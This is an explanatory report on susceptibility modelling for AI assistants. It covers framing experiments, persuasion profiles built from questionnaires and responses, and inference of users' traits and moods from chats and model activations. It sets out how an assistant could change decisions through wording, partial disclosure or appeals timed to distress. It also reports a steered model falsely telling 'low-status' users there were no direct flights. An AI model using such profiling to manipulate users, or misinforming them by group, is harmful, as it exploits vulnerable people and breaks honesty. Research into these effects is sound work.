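# Modelling how susceptible each user is to influence in AI systems that provide information

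## What it means to model a user's susceptibility

A susceptibility model estimates how much a person's beliefs or choices shift depending on what they are told and how it is worded. An AI assistant can keep such a model of each user and word its answers accordingly. For example, if a patient asks about an operation that 90% of patients survive, the assistant can write that 90% survive or that 10% die. Both statements are true and give the same information, but some patients would agree to the operation after reading the first and refuse it after reading the second. A system that could predict which patients would respond this way could change their decisions without saying anything false.

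The estimate of a user's susceptibility can be an explicit profile, such as a row of scores in a database, or a pattern that a model learned in training, visible only in how its answers vary from user to user.

### Framing effects

Psychologists call it a framing effect when describing the same facts in different words changes what people choose. The operation example is close to a real experiment. In *On the elicitation of preferences for alternative therapies*, McNeil, Pauker and colleagues (1982) gave 238 patients with various chronic conditions, 491 graduate students and 424 physicians a summary of the results of surgery and radiation therapy for lung cancer, then asked them to imagine having the disease and choose a treatment. Some read the chances of living and others the chances of dying. In all three groups, surgery appealed considerably more to those who read the chances of living.

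In *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions*, Tversky and Kahneman (1986) describe people choosing between surgery and radiation after reading the same statistics framed as either survival or deaths. Out of 100 surgery patients, 90 live through the operation and its aftermath, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. The corresponding figures for radiation are 100, 77 and 22. Of the 247 people who read the survival version, 18% chose radiation, compared with 44% of the 336 who read the mortality version. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the difference to people giving more weight to cutting the risk of immediate death from 10% to nothing than to raising the survival rate from 90% to 100%. Experienced physicians were no less affected than clinic patients, despite their medical knowledge.

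Theories of rational choice usually assume that if a person would recognise on reflection that two descriptions fit the same problem, both should lead to the same choice. Tversky and Kahneman call this rule invariance. The best-known violation comes from their paper *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice* (1981), in which students chose between two programmes to fight a disease that would otherwise kill 600 people. When students read that the first programme would save 200 people for certain, 72% preferred it to a one-in-three chance of saving all 600. A second group read that 400 people would die under the first programme, which is the same outcome, and only 22% chose that programme.

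Prospect theory, their explanation for this, holds that people value outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and that each further unit of gain or loss counts for a little less. If v is the value a person puts on an outcome, saving 200 lives is worth more than a third of saving 600, or v(200) > v(600)/3, so people prefer the sure rescue to the gamble. Similarly, 400 deaths are more than two-thirds as bad as 600, or v(−400) < (2/3) × v(−600), so people prefer the gamble to the certain loss. (This leaves out the theory's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities.) The preference flips because "saved" and "die" set different reference points.

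None of these people had the illnesses they were asked about, and a patient with a real tumour may well read the figures more carefully. They also did not all respond alike, and a susceptibility model is meant to capture that variation. Tversky and Kahneman say that their value curve does not describe some individuals well, and that the frame a person adopts depends partly on their norms, habits and characteristics.

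### Susceptibility as an individual treatment effect

A framing experiment measures how far a wording moves a group. For one person, statisticians write the effect as a difference:

Yᵢ(m) − Yᵢ(m₀)

Here, a user's "susceptibility" to a message is the difference between what the user would believe or do after receiving it and what the same user would believe or do, on the same occasion, after receiving a stated alternative message or no message at all. This difference is called an individual treatment effect. It is written Yᵢ(m) − Yᵢ(m₀), where i is the user, m is the message, m₀ is the alternative or no message, and Yᵢ is what the user would believe or do in each case.

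In the operation example, let m be "90% survive" and m₀ be "10% die", and let Y equal 1 if the patient agrees to the operation and 0 if not. The difference is 1 for a patient who agrees only after the survival wording, 0 for a patient who would decide the same way after either wording, and −1 for the rare patient who agrees only after the death wording. Y can also be a rating, such as how safe the operation seems to the patient. Work on persuasion by language models often uses attitude change. Following older social psychology, *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion* (2026) defines this as a shift in the direction or strength of someone's evaluation of a thing, an idea or a policy.

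A user's susceptibility to a message depends as much on the comparison message as on the message itself. Holland (1986) argues in *Statistics and Causal Inference* that the effect of a cause is always relative to another cause. A patient may respond strongly to "90% survive" when the alternative is "10% die", and hardly at all when the alternative is a sentence that gives both numbers. The assistant has to word the information somehow, and it is not obvious which wording should count as the neutral baseline.

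Nobody can observe the difference directly, because the patient reads one message and makes one decision, and what they would have done after the other message stays unknown. Holland calls this the fundamental problem of causal inference. Holland shows that testing both messages on the same patient relies on two assumptions: that the response does not depend on when the test takes place, and that the first test does not affect the second. Both usually hold when someone flicks a light switch both ways to learn what it does. But a patient who has read that 90% survive already knows that 10% die, and may have made up their mind. Trying the other wording on a similar patient requires a different assumption, that the two patients respond identically.

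Researchers can estimate the average effect of a message across many people if they assign messages at random. This average can hide large differences between people, as the lung cancer figures show. If the two groups were comparable and everyone who did not choose radiation chose surgery, then 82% chose surgery under the survival wording and 56% under the mortality wording, a gap of 26 percentage points. These figures would arise if 26% of people chose surgery only under the survival wording and the wording made no difference to the other 74%. They would also arise if 44% chose surgery only under the survival wording and 18% only under the mortality wording, in which case the wording would determine the choice of 62% of people. Researchers could not tell these two populations apart by collecting more data of the same kind.

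Holland himself warns that when effects vary a lot between people, the average may be irrelevant to a particular person, however carefully it was estimated. As a partial check, he suggests estimating the average separately in several subgroups to see whether it differs. Susceptibility models go further by replacing the average for everyone with the average for people who resemble the user, or with the user's own earlier responses. These models are only as good as the assumption that the resemblance holds.

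### Influence strategies and how closely people read

One way to influence a patient is to reword a statistic. Another is to add something that makes agreement more attractive without changing the facts about the operation. An influence strategy is a general way of doing the latter. Most work on adaptive persuasion uses a list of strategies from the psychologist Robert Cialdini. The table follows the summary of that list in *Adaptive persuasive messaging to increase service retention* (Kaptein and van Halteren, 2012), but the examples are invented for this report.

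| Strategy | What it relies on | Example from an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Reciprocity | People feel obliged to return a favour | "I've compared four hospitals for you, so please do book the appointment." |
| Scarcity | People value what is rare | "There are two slots left this month." |
| Authority | People trust a legitimate expert | "Your surgeon recommends it." |
| Commitment and consistency | People try to act as they said they would | "Last week you told me you wanted this over with." |
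| Consensus | People do as others do | "Most patients in your position have the operation." |
| Liking | People say yes to those they like | Weeks of friendly conversation, then the suggestion |

Other authors have counted 40, 64 or more than 100 strategies, depending on how finely they divide them. Cialdini's six are all ways of making a request, whatever the request is for. An appeal to authority can urge someone to have an operation, join a gym or take out a loan. Some of the examples also carry real information, since a surgeon's recommendation is a reason to have an operation. Philosophers disagree on the separate question of whether a particular use is manipulation, meaning influence that is wrongful because of how it works on the person.

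The usual explanation for why such cues work is the elaboration likelihood model of the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo, which describes two routes by which a message can change an attitude. On the central route a person weighs the arguments, while on the peripheral route they rely on surrounding cues, such as who is speaking or how many others have agreed. The route depends on whether the person is motivated and able to think the message through. According to Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model*, attitudes formed on the central route tend to last longer and predict later behaviour better. Relying on cues can still be reasonable, since, as Kaptein and van Halteren point out, "almost out of stock" often does mean that many earlier customers judged the product worth buying.

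The model suggests that people who think less about a message should rely more on cues, and a system that adapts its messages could look for this. Researchers have used a trait called need for cognition, roughly how much a person enjoys and seeks out effortful thinking, to predict who will scrutinise arguments. But Kaptein and van Halteren cite a meta-analysis that found mixed results for the effect of argument strength, which experimenters often vary to tell the two routes apart. Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) observe that the model and its main rival, the heuristic-systematic model, both assume two qualitatively different modes of persuasion, so their agreement is not independent support for that assumption. The physicians in the lung cancer study were surely able to think about survival rates, yet the wording influenced them as well. They may have lacked motivation because their own health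 was not at stake, or framing may also work on careful readers.

### Four things that "easily persuaded" can mean

Someone who describes a patient as easily persuaded may mean that the patient tends to go along with many sorts of requests, whatever the topic and whoever is asking. In the notation above, the effects are large on average across many messages and outcomes. Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues (2009), in *Can You Be Persuaded?*, found that people's susceptibility to Cialdini's principles was related to whether they complied with a request that came with a persuasive cue.

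Calling a user susceptible may instead refer to one influence strategy. Many people who ignore an expert's advice will follow what their neighbours do. A strategy that persuades some people can even make others less compliant. Kaptein and van Halteren report earlier work in which appeals to authority raised compliance on average but could lower it for up to 35% of people. Mayer, Thiesse and Fleisch (2014), in *Persuasive Messages*, describe how reminding people of an earlier commitment made those with a strong preference for consistency more compliant and those with a weak one less so. A single score for general persuadability would miss both patterns.

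Susceptibility may also be specific to one issue. A patient with no settled view on an operation may be open to influence on that question but not on religion or politics. The same person's susceptibility therefore depends on what the outcome Y measures, and an estimate from one topic may be a poor predictor for another.

Or the patient may be frightened, exhausted or in pain tonight, and so less able to weigh arguments. Simply Psychology lists the recipient's mood at that moment among the peripheral cues. Distress, like money trouble or lack of knowledge, is a form of vulnerability, a condition that makes a person easier to influence against their own interests. An estimate made tonight may be wrong by the weekend, so a system that records it as a character trait makes an error. But the patient may make the decision tonight, so an accurate reading of a temporary state can matter more than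 any stable trait.

### Susceptibility as one part of a user model

Most of what a helpful assistant might want to know about the patient has nothing to do with susceptibility. The patient may be a nurse who needs no explanation of anaesthesia, may prefer short answers, or may want above all to be back at work by spring. A system's user model covers what the user knows, wants and prefers, and a susceptibility model is one part of it. An assistant that knows the patient wants to return to work can choose relevant facts, such as the recovery time. The fact that the patient says yes more often to survival figures only helps it predict which of two equally informative sentences is more likely to get a yes.

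Predicting a user's choice is different from predicting their susceptibility. A patient who will certainly agree to an operation under either of two wordings has a high predicted rate of agreement but zero susceptibility to the wording. Information about what a patient knows can also be information about their susceptibility, because a patient who knows little about medicine may be easier to sway.

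In *Selecting Effective Means to Any End*, Kaptein and Eckles (2010) distinguished persuasion profiling from adapting to a person's preferences. A music recommender, in their example, adapts to which songs a person likes, whereas a persuasion profile lists the expected effects of several influence strategies on one person. They were concerned that a profile learned in one context can serve unrelated ends in another, and that systems using these profiles generally work less well if they disclose what they are doing.

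A susceptibility model can cover which information a user is given as well as how it is worded. *Towards Strategic Persuasion with Language Models* (2025), an experimental study, treats persuasion as a choice of which information to reveal, and notes that revealing part of it often persuades better than revealing everything or nothing. For example, an assistant could give two patients accurate but incomplete information by telling one only about the five-year survival rate and the other only about the risk of dying in surgery.

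### The working parts

Whatever its purpose, a system that adapts its influence to each user needs signals about the user, an estimate of how they will respond, a way to choose a message, and feedback on how they responded.

The system estimates a user's susceptibility from signals, which can come from a questionnaire, past behaviour, the conversation itself or sensors. It must be able to recognise the same person again, but Kaptein and van Halteren note that it need not know who that person is. A browser cookie is enough. For a new user, the estimate is little more than the average for everyone else, and it becomes more personal as the system collects more of the user's responses.

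To choose a message, a system needs more than one way to pursue the same goal. Kaptein and van Halteren's example is a digital exercise coach that can have users set targets, connect them with other users, or pass on an instructor's advice. Designers of earlier systems had to write each version in advance, but a language model can compose a new one for each user. Kellogg Insight's *Is AI Mastering the Art of Persuasion?* says that most research on personalised persuasion has matched messages to a single personality trait, while generative AI can use much more information about a person at once.

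The hardest part to get right is feedback, where the system updates its model from how the user responds. Kaptein and van Halteren describe a user who runs for 20 minutes, 14 hours after an instructor prompts them to run for 30. The prompt may have partly worked, or the user may have been going for a run anyway. The same problem arises in the operation example. If the assistant writes that 90% survive and the patient books the operation, the booking does not show what the patient would have done after the other message. A system that counts every booking as a success for the wording will credit it with decisions the patient would have made regardless.

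## Measuring susceptibility with questionnaires and past responses

A system can learn how a user responds to an influence strategy by asking the user, or by trying the strategy and recording what happens. *Personalizing persuasive technologies* (2015) describes both approaches, with three systems that researchers built and deployed. A questionnaire lets the system estimate a user's susceptibility before it sends its first message, but people may not know what influences them. Recording behaviour avoids that problem, but the system has to send the same person many messages before it learns much.

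### The Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale

Much of the research on persuasion profiles uses the Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale, a questionnaire that Kaptein and three co-authors introduced in *Adaptive persuasive systems* (2012). People rate their agreement with statements about themselves, and their answers give a score for each of Cialdini's six strategies. The researchers started with 32 statements. Agreeing with "I always follow advice from my general practitioner" counts towards authority, and "When my favourite shampoo is almost out of stock I buy two bottles" counts towards scarcity. "I always pay back a favour" counts towards reciprocity, and "It is important to me to fit in" counts towards consensus, often called social proof.

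The researchers validated the scale on 215 people with principal component analysis, a method that looks for groups of statements that the same people tend to agree with. If susceptibility to authority is a real trait, someone who agrees with one authority statement should tend to agree with the others. Mayer and colleagues, who later reanalysed the project's data, report that the components accounted for 52% of the variation in the answers and that the scores were moderately reliable. This shows that people answer related statements fairly consistently, but not that their answers predict what they do. For example, someone may score high on authority because they like to think of themselves as a sensible patient, even if authority has little influence on their behaviour.

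### The snacking trial

To test the scores against behaviour, the researchers used them to choose text messages urging people to eat fewer snacks. Participants kept an online food diary for two weeks and received one message a day in the second week. Each message relied on authority, commitment, consensus or scarcity. The researchers left out reciprocity and liking because a text message can hardly do someone a favour or come from a person they like. Some participants received messages that matched their highest score, some their lowest, and the rest a random mix.

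According to *Adaptive persuasive systems*, matched messages reduced snacking more than random or mismatched ones among 73 participants. Mayer and colleagues got a different result from the same trial. They included only the 55 people who had made at least two diary entries in each week, and their statistical model accounted for differences in people's starting levels and for similarity between one day's snacking and the next. Unhealthy snacks fell from 1.10 to 0.65 a day with matched messages (40%) and from 1.14 to 0.47 with random messages (59%). With mismatched messages they went from 1.21 to 1.27, which was not a statistically significant change.

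Mismatched messages did significantly worse than matched or random ones, so the scores seem to carry some information about which appeals will fail. The difference between matched and random messages was not significant, but 39 people are too few to support Mayer and colleagues' conclusion that the two are equally effective. Their 95% confidence interval runs from random messages preventing 0.68 more snacks a day than matched ones to matched messages preventing 0.22 more. They suspect that people tire of the same appeal every day, so variety makes up for poor matching. The people in the analysis were also unusually persistent, since only 112 of the 333 who filled in the questionnaire ever started the diary.

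### Whether the scores measure different things

A profile with six scores is more useful than a single score only if the six measure different things. Vargheese, Collinson and Masthoff (2020), in *Exploring susceptibility measures to persuasion*, tested whether they do with 302 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. They used the original 32 statements and wrote ten more for unity, a seventh strategy Cialdini added later that appeals to a shared identity.

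Removing statements that fitted several groups or none left five groups: unity, commitment, consensus, reciprocity and scarcity. The statements about liking and authority did not form stable groups of their own. For liking, this may be because someone who agrees with "I accept advice from my social network" could be thinking of people they like, a group they belong to, or what most people do. The result for authority is more awkward, because authority was one of the four strategies in the snacking trial.

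Vargheese and colleagues also tested whether the scores predicted behaviour. The survey ended with one of seven messages, chosen at random for each participant, asking them to complete an optional personality test, and 53% did so. If the scores predicted behaviour, people with high scarcity scores, for example, should have been especially likely to comply after the scarcity message. The scores of people who complied did not differ significantly from the scores of those who refused for any of the five strategies. Each comparison involved only 32 to 59 people and the messages were mild, so the study could easily have missed a modest relationship.

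When the researchers pooled all the participants, whatever message they had read, higher scores for unity, scarcity and consensus were associated with completing the test. The relationships were weak, and none would remain significant after a standard correction for running five tests. If they are real, they suggest that the questionnaire measures a general willingness to go along with requests better than susceptibility to one particular strategy. That would fit the earlier finding by Kaptein, Markopoulos and colleagues that self-reported susceptibility was related to compliance. In *We will make you like our research*, Modic, Anderson and Palomäki (2018) assembled a scale from items in existing questionnaires to measure general susceptibility.

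### Profiles built from behaviour

Kaptein and Eckles report two experiments that measured people's responses directly in *Heterogeneity in the effects of online persuasion* (2012). In one, 179 students rated science fiction novels, each presented with a supposed reason for its selection. Some reasons were persuasive, such as the novel having sold over a million copies, and others were neutral. By comparing a student's ratings across these reasons, the researchers could estimate how much each persuasive strategy affected that student.

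Appeals to consensus raised ratings on average, but the estimated effect was negative for 41% of the students. Each student rated only two books per strategy, so many of these estimates could be noise. For 13% of students the effect was negative by a statistically significant margin. Standard personality questionnaires, including one for need for cognition, explained only a small part of the differences between people. (The Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale was not among them.)

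In the second experiment, 70 students used a mock online bookshop in three sessions, about a week apart, to test whether their responses to the strategies merely reflected passing moods. The differences between students largely persisted, so moods cannot account for most of them. This supports the idea that people differ lastingly in which strategies suit them. But because the experiment had no neutral messages for comparison, it cannot show that a strategy keeps backfiring on the same person.

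### Updating a profile after each response

Outside an experiment, a system builds its profile of each user one response at a time. Kaptein and van Halteren give the example of a hotel that wants visitors to use its revolving door, which keeps the heat in, instead of the sliding door beside it. A camera recognises returning visitors, a screen shows each one a message, and the camera records which door they take.

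The system needs an estimate of how often each message works on a given visitor, including a visitor it has never seen. A Beta distribution is a common way to express this estimate, because it describes a belief about an unknown success rate. Beta(a, b) has a mean of a/(a + b) and roughly represents the belief of someone who has seen a successes and b failures. After s successes and f failures, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + s, b + f).

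Suppose the system starts with a Beta(2, 8) prior for every strategy, because such messages have worked about 20% of the time with other people. It then shows a visitor five authority messages, three of which succeed, and five consensus messages, none of which succeed.

| Strategy | Starting belief | Successes | Raw success rate | Updated belief | Estimated rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authority | Beta(2, 8) | 3 of 5 | 0.60 | Beta(5, 10) | 5/15 ≈ 0.33 |
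| Consensus | Beta(2, 8) | 0 of 5 | 0.00 | Beta(2, 13) | 2/15 ≈ 0.13 |

The estimates are much less extreme than the raw rates. The starting belief counts as ten observations and the visitor's own responses as five, so the estimate for authority is a weighted average of the two:

(10 × 0.20 + 5 × 0.60) / 15 ≈ 0.33

Statisticians call this pull towards the population average shrinkage. It is useful because five responses are weak evidence. If consensus messages work 20% of the time on everyone, about one person in three will ignore five in a row, and it would be wrong to conclude that consensus never works on them. Averaged over many users, shrunken estimates are closer to the truth than raw rates. The pull weakens as the system records more responses. If 30 of 50 authority messages had succeeded, the raw rate would be the same 0.60, but the estimate would be 32/60, or 0.53.

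Shrinkage works worst for unusual people. The system treats someone who reacts badly to experts like everyone else until it has collected enough failures to outweigh its initial estimate.

The Beta distributions also show how uncertain the system's estimates are. Given the figures in the table, there is still about an 8% chance that consensus works better than authority on this visitor. If the system dropped consensus now, it would collect no more data to test this, so it needs a rule for choosing messages while it is still learning.

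### Why a success rate is not an effect

The estimate of 0.33 is the predicted probability that the visitor will take the revolving door after an authority message. Susceptibility is the difference the message makes, so the system must subtract the probability that the visitor would have taken the door without a message. If that probability is 0.30, the authority message raises it by only 0.03, and the consensus message lowers it by 0.17.

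The baseline matters most when comparing people. Another visitor might take the revolving door 25% of the time after an authority message and 5% of the time without one. This visitor has the lower success rate, but the message has a much larger effect, 0.20 compared with 0.03 for the first. A profile made of success rates would rank the two visitors in the wrong order.

When a system chooses between two messages to the same person, the baseline cancels out, so the message with the higher success rate also has the larger effect. This is presumably why designers of adaptive systems can often manage without the baseline. But the system still needs it to determine whether sending nothing would be better. To estimate the baseline, the system has to withhold the message on some occasions and choose those occasions at random, because otherwise it may send messages when the person was already more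 likely to act.

### Tests of adaptive systems in the field

In *Adaptive Persuasive Messages in an E-Commerce Setting*, Kaptein (2011) built profiles of this kind for an online shop's customers. The system used Bayesian learning, as in the example above, to adapt its influence strategies to each customer's responses. It brought in more revenue than a version that did not adapt, and Kaptein believed it was the first working system evaluated with profiles built as it ran. However, revenue is evidence of individual susceptibility only if a trial separates the benefit of learning about each customer from the benefit of varying the appeals.

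The email trial by Kaptein and van Halteren included a group for this purpose. It took place in a commercial fitness service whose users wore an activity monitor and had to connect it to a computer to upload their data. Users who had not uploaded data for three days received a reminder, and another after six days. In the first half of 2011 the researchers randomly assigned new users to one of four versions of these emails and analysed the 1,129 who received at least three reminders.

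The control group received the plain reminder. For the other groups, the email could include a short paragraph based on authority, consensus or scarcity, such as one saying that experienced coaches recommend frequent uploads. One group always received an authority paragraph, because 80 people in a pretest had rated authority the most motivating. Another received a random choice of paragraph or none, and the adaptive group received whatever each member's profile suggested. An email counted as a success if the user uploaded data within 24 hours of opening it.

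| Emails | Successful reminders | Users who dropped out |
|---|---|---|
| Plain reminder | 28.5% | 25.1% |
| Always authority | 24.2% | 26.0% |
| Random | 25.6% | 20.8% |
| Adaptive | 26.3% | 18.9% |

The plain reminder had the highest raw success rate, though the overall differences between groups were not statistically significant. The result also illustrates the baseline problem. The adaptive emails had a raw success rate of 26.3%, about two percentage points lower than the plain reminder's. Every group received emails, so the trial cannot show the effect of the reminder itself.

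Kaptein and van Halteren base their case for the adaptive system on how the success rate changed over time. Reminders became less effective the more of them a user received, and the decline was slower in the adaptive group than in the plain and authority groups. However, the adaptive group did not do significantly better than the random group (p = 0.13), and the differences in dropout were not significant overall. As in the reanalysis of the snacking trial, it remains possible that variety produced most of the benefit.

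However, the system had little chance to learn. Users in the adaptive group received about nine reminders on average across four types of message, so the system had only two or three responses per type. Each starting belief carried the weight of only about one and a half observations, calculated from the mean and variance that the researchers report, compared with ten in the example above. The researchers had also set the expected success rates at between 39% and 52%, well above what any group achieved.

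The trial does contain evidence that people differ, since the statistical model fitted the data significantly better when it allowed each strategy's effect to vary between users. But this does not mean that nine emails are enough to find out how a given user responds to each strategy.

The study also gives a reason to distrust self-reports. People in the pretest said the authority messages would motivate them most, rating them 4.21 out of 7 on average, against 3.46 for the plain reminder. In the field trial, however, the group that received only authority messages had the lowest raw success rate of the four. The pretest and the trial involved different people, so the results don't test whether individuals can predict their own behaviour, but they do show that asking people which message would work can be a poor guide to which one does.

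### Numeracy and framing effects

All these trials concern appeals that designers add to a request. Researchers studying framing effects have looked at other traits that might predict who responds, such as numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. In *Numeracy and Decision Making*, Peters, Västfjäll and colleagues (2006) measured numeracy with short problems about probabilities and percentages. They then asked people to judge students' work from exam results, telling some that a student had answered 74% correctly and others that the student had answered 26% incorrectly. The wording affected people with low numeracy more, perhaps because numerate people find it easier to convert one figure into the other.

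Highly numerate people can still be influenced by how a choice is presented. In another of their experiments, people rated a bet with a 7 in 36 chance of winning $9. Highly numerate people found the bet more attractive if they would otherwise lose 5 cents than if they would otherwise win nothing, even though losing 5 cents is worse. They probably compared the two amounts, and $9 looks good next to 5 cents.

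Later work supports a link between numeracy and framing in choices like the disease problem. *Dissecting the Risky-Choice Framing Effect* (Peters and Levin, 2008) found that highly numerate people's choices depended almost entirely on how attractive they found each option on its own, while the frame had a large additional effect on less numerate people. General cognitive ability appears to matter less. *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability* (Stanovich and West, 2008) found no correlation between ability and framing effects when each person saw only one version of a problem.

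To measure one person's framing response, researchers have to show that person both versions, usually with other tasks or several days in between. Someone who remembers their first answer may repeat it to be consistent, and so appear immune to framing. With that caveat, *Individual Differences in Adult Decision-Making Competence* (Bruine de Bruin, Parker and Fischhoff, 2007) found that resistance to framing was moderately consistent across problems and sittings. *A New Look at Framing Effects* (Levin and colleagues, 2002) compared different types of framing in the same people and found that the effects were largely independent. A patient who is swayed by survival figures may therefore respond quite differently to framing when choosing between a sure outcome and a gamble.

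### Whether a profile carries over to another domain

Kaptein and van Halteren argue that influence strategies can help predict how people will respond in a different context, because the strategies are not tied to a particular request. If so, a profile that a fitness service learned could help a bank or a hospital. The Susceptibility to Persuasion Scale depends on the same assumption, since it uses answers about shampoo and doctors to choose messages about snacks. Mismatched messages failed in the snacking trial, which gives the assumption some support.

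The behavioural evidence is thinner. The book experiments, the online shop and the email trial each profiled and tested people in a single setting. Some of what was learned probably won't transfer to other settings, because how a person responds to authority depends on which authority it is. Someone who ignores a fitness coach may follow a surgeon's advice exactly. A direct test of transfer would build profiles in one setting and then, in another, randomly assign people to receive either the strategy their profile favours or one picked at random.

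## Inferring susceptibility from conversations and sensors

A conversational assistant can learn a lot about its users without giving them a questionnaire or testing influence strategies on them. People tell it about their lives when they ask for help, and their wording reveals more than they intend. Some assistants also keep records of earlier conversations, and some run on devices that measure heart rate or pupil size. A system can infer traits, circumstances and moods from these signals, though the accuracy ranges from very good to barely better than guessing.

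### What users disclose

For *Inferential Privacy Leakage in Anonymized Conversational AI Logs*, Zaman and Garimella (2026) collected 1.24 million messages that people in Brazil, India, Nigeria and Pakistan had sent to ChatGPT and agreed to share. A language model labelled 34.5% of the messages as containing personal information. The median user first disclosed something personal 14% of the way through their chat history.

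Much of this information is relevant to a user's vulnerability. Of the messages with personal information, 11.6% concerned the user's mental state, personality or mood, 5.9% wealth or salary, 3.9% physical health, and only 1.5% age. Users may therefore reveal to an assistant that they are worried or short of money before they reveal their age.

The labels need careful interpretation. After reading 200 of the messages themselves, Zaman and Garimella warn that a description of fear or detachment is not enough for a diagnosis, and that a first-person statement in a riddle is not evidence about the user. A user who asks about debt may also be asking on a friend's behalf.

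### What wording implies

People can reveal where they live and how old they are without stating either. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a writer who complains about traffic near the Industrial Area roundabout and crowds before Maghrib, the Muslim sunset prayer. Industrial Area is a district of Doha. The writer also remembers watching the opening of the 2010 Asian Games after school. The paper puts the writer's age at around 28 to 33, which fits someone who was between 12 and 17 in 2010.

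To test this on real conversations, Zaman and Garimella removed messages in which users declared their age, gender, family role, religion or ethnicity. They gave the rest of 1,057 users' messages to Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, and asked it to infer each user's country, gender and age bracket. The table shows F1 scores, which combine how often a method's guesses are right with the share of each category's members it finds. A perfect score is 1.

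| Attribute | Always guessing the most common answer | Conventional classifier | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| Gender | 0.52 | 0.64 | 0.76 |
| Age bracket | 0.23 | 0.48 | 0.51 |

The result for country is the least surprising, because a history written in Portuguese suggests Brazil whatever its topic. For age, the language model was hardly better than the conventional classifier. When the model inferred country or gender correctly, it typically needed only the first 5% of the user's history, compared with 70% for age.

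The model's mistakes followed stereotypes. It took 165 of the 360 women for men, often because they asked about technical subjects. It identified only 53% of the Pakistani users, and tended to place people with technical skills or fluent English in the United States or Britain. It identified none of the 59 users aged 45 or over. A system that used these inferences to choose what to tell people would repeatedly misjudge the same groups, and collecting more messages from those users would not necessarily correct the errors.

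Zaman and Garimella could compare ChatGPT histories with search and viewing histories for 212 of the Indian users. ChatGPT histories were the best source for inferring age, education and voting preference, while Google searches were the best for income. Voting preference was still hard to infer, with a best score of 0.52.

### Personality traits

Psychologists often describe personality using the "Big Five" traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. A system that matches its messages to personality could try to infer these traits from a conversation instead of a questionnaire.

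In *Can LLMs Infer Personality from Real-World Conversations?*, Zhu, Jin and Coifman (2025) tested three language models on interviews in which American adults talked about recent emotional and social experiences. They compared the models' estimates of each person's traits with the scores of 518 interviewees who had validly completed a ten-item personality questionnaire in the same session. The highest correlation for any trait was 0.25, for conscientiousness, so the estimates accounted for about 6% of the variation in people's scores. A questionnaire this short measures personality only roughly, so even perfect estimates would not have reached a correlation of 1. Newer models may also do better.

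Nevertheless, one model gave almost the same trait scores in three runs on the same interviews. This consistency could easily mislead a designer into thinking the trait had been measured well. More text did not solve the problem either. Correlations were higher with 1,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) than with 100, but using the whole interview did not raise them further.

A chatbot can infer personality more accurately by steering the conversation. In *Large Language Models Can Infer Personality from Free-Form User Interactions* (2024), a chatbot based on GPT-4 was most accurate when it was instructed to draw out information about personality, with an average correlation of 0.44. Users might well mistake this questioning for friendly interest.

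Ordinary chat histories also contain some information about personality. Desmarais (2026), in *AI can predict your personality from chat history, study finds*, reports that researchers at ETH Zurich trained a model on more than 62,000 chats from 668 ChatGPT users in the United States and Britain. The model predicted personality traits with up to 60% accuracy. By comparison, guessing would be right half the time if a trait had two equally common categories, and a third of the time if it had three.

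### Reading user attributes from a model's activations

These studies use a model's output as the estimate. Researchers can also look inside a model for information about the user while the model does another task, such as planning a holiday. *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2024) did this with LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open model whose internal workings anyone can inspect.

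A language model passes text through a series of layers. At each layer it represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. In LLaMa2Chat-13B the list has 5,120 numbers. A linear probe is a simple classifier that uses a weighted sum of these numbers to predict something, such as whether the user is a man.

To train probes, the researchers needed conversations with users whose attributes they knew. They had GPT-3.5 and LLaMa2Chat write them, with instructions such as to make the user male and to let the conversation reflect it. GPT-4 then guessed the attributes from the finished conversations, and its guesses matched the intended label 88% of the time for age, 93% for gender and 95% for socioeconomic status. (It could rarely determine education unless the conversation stated it.)

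To get the model to represent the attribute at a known place in the text, the researchers then followed the last user message with the start of a sentence in the chatbot's voice, such as "I think the age of this user is". They recorded the activations at the final token, where the model is about to predict the next word.

For each category, such as "adolescent" or "older adult", they then trained a probe of the form

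p = σ(θ · x)

Here x is the list of activations, θ is a list of learned weights, and θ · x is the weighted sum. The function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns this sum into a probability, so a sum of 2 gives 0.88 and a sum of −2 gives 0.12. For each layer, the researchers trained separate probes on 80% of the conversations and tested them on the other 20%. In the best layers, the probes were right 98% of the time for age, 94% for gender, 96% for education and 97% for socioeconomic status.

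Chen and colleagues also tested whether changing the activations would change the answers. They trained a second set of probes without the added sentence and used the weights as directions. For example, adding a multiple of the direction for high socioeconomic status to the activations should make the model answer as if the user were rich. For each attribute, they took 30 questions, generated answers with the activations shifted in opposite directions, and asked GPT-4 which answer suited which type of user. GPT-4 matched them correctly for 93% to 100% of the questions, depending on the attribute.

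Some of the changes affected the facts a user would receive. When asked about getting to Hawaii, the chatbot first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

### The dashboard study

The researchers built the probes into a chatbot interface called TalkTuner, whose dashboard showed the user's inferred age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation. Users could also set an attribute and have the chatbot answer again. In the study, 19 people asked for advice on a party outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. They used an ordinary chat window for one task, the dashboard for another, and the dashboard with controls for the third.

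After six turns, the dashboard was right 78% of the time on average across age, gender and education. The researchers did not ask participants about their socioeconomic status. Across all turns, the dashboard was right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

The study provides little evidence of how well the probes distinguish between real people, because its participants were so alike. All 19 were adults with a degree, and 11 were women. If neither of the two participants over 35 was over 64, a dashboard that described everyone as an adult woman with a college education would have been right 86% of the time, which is higher than the 78% reported.

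The study offers more evidence about how people react to seeing such a model. Participants strongly wanted to see the model, with an average rating of 6.11 out of 7, although five found it uncomfortable and seven had privacy concerns. Nearly half found biased responses by changing the settings. One participant asked for a ten-day Maldives itinerary and got an eight-day one after setting his socioeconomic status to low. Three people received more detailed answers when they set their gender to male.

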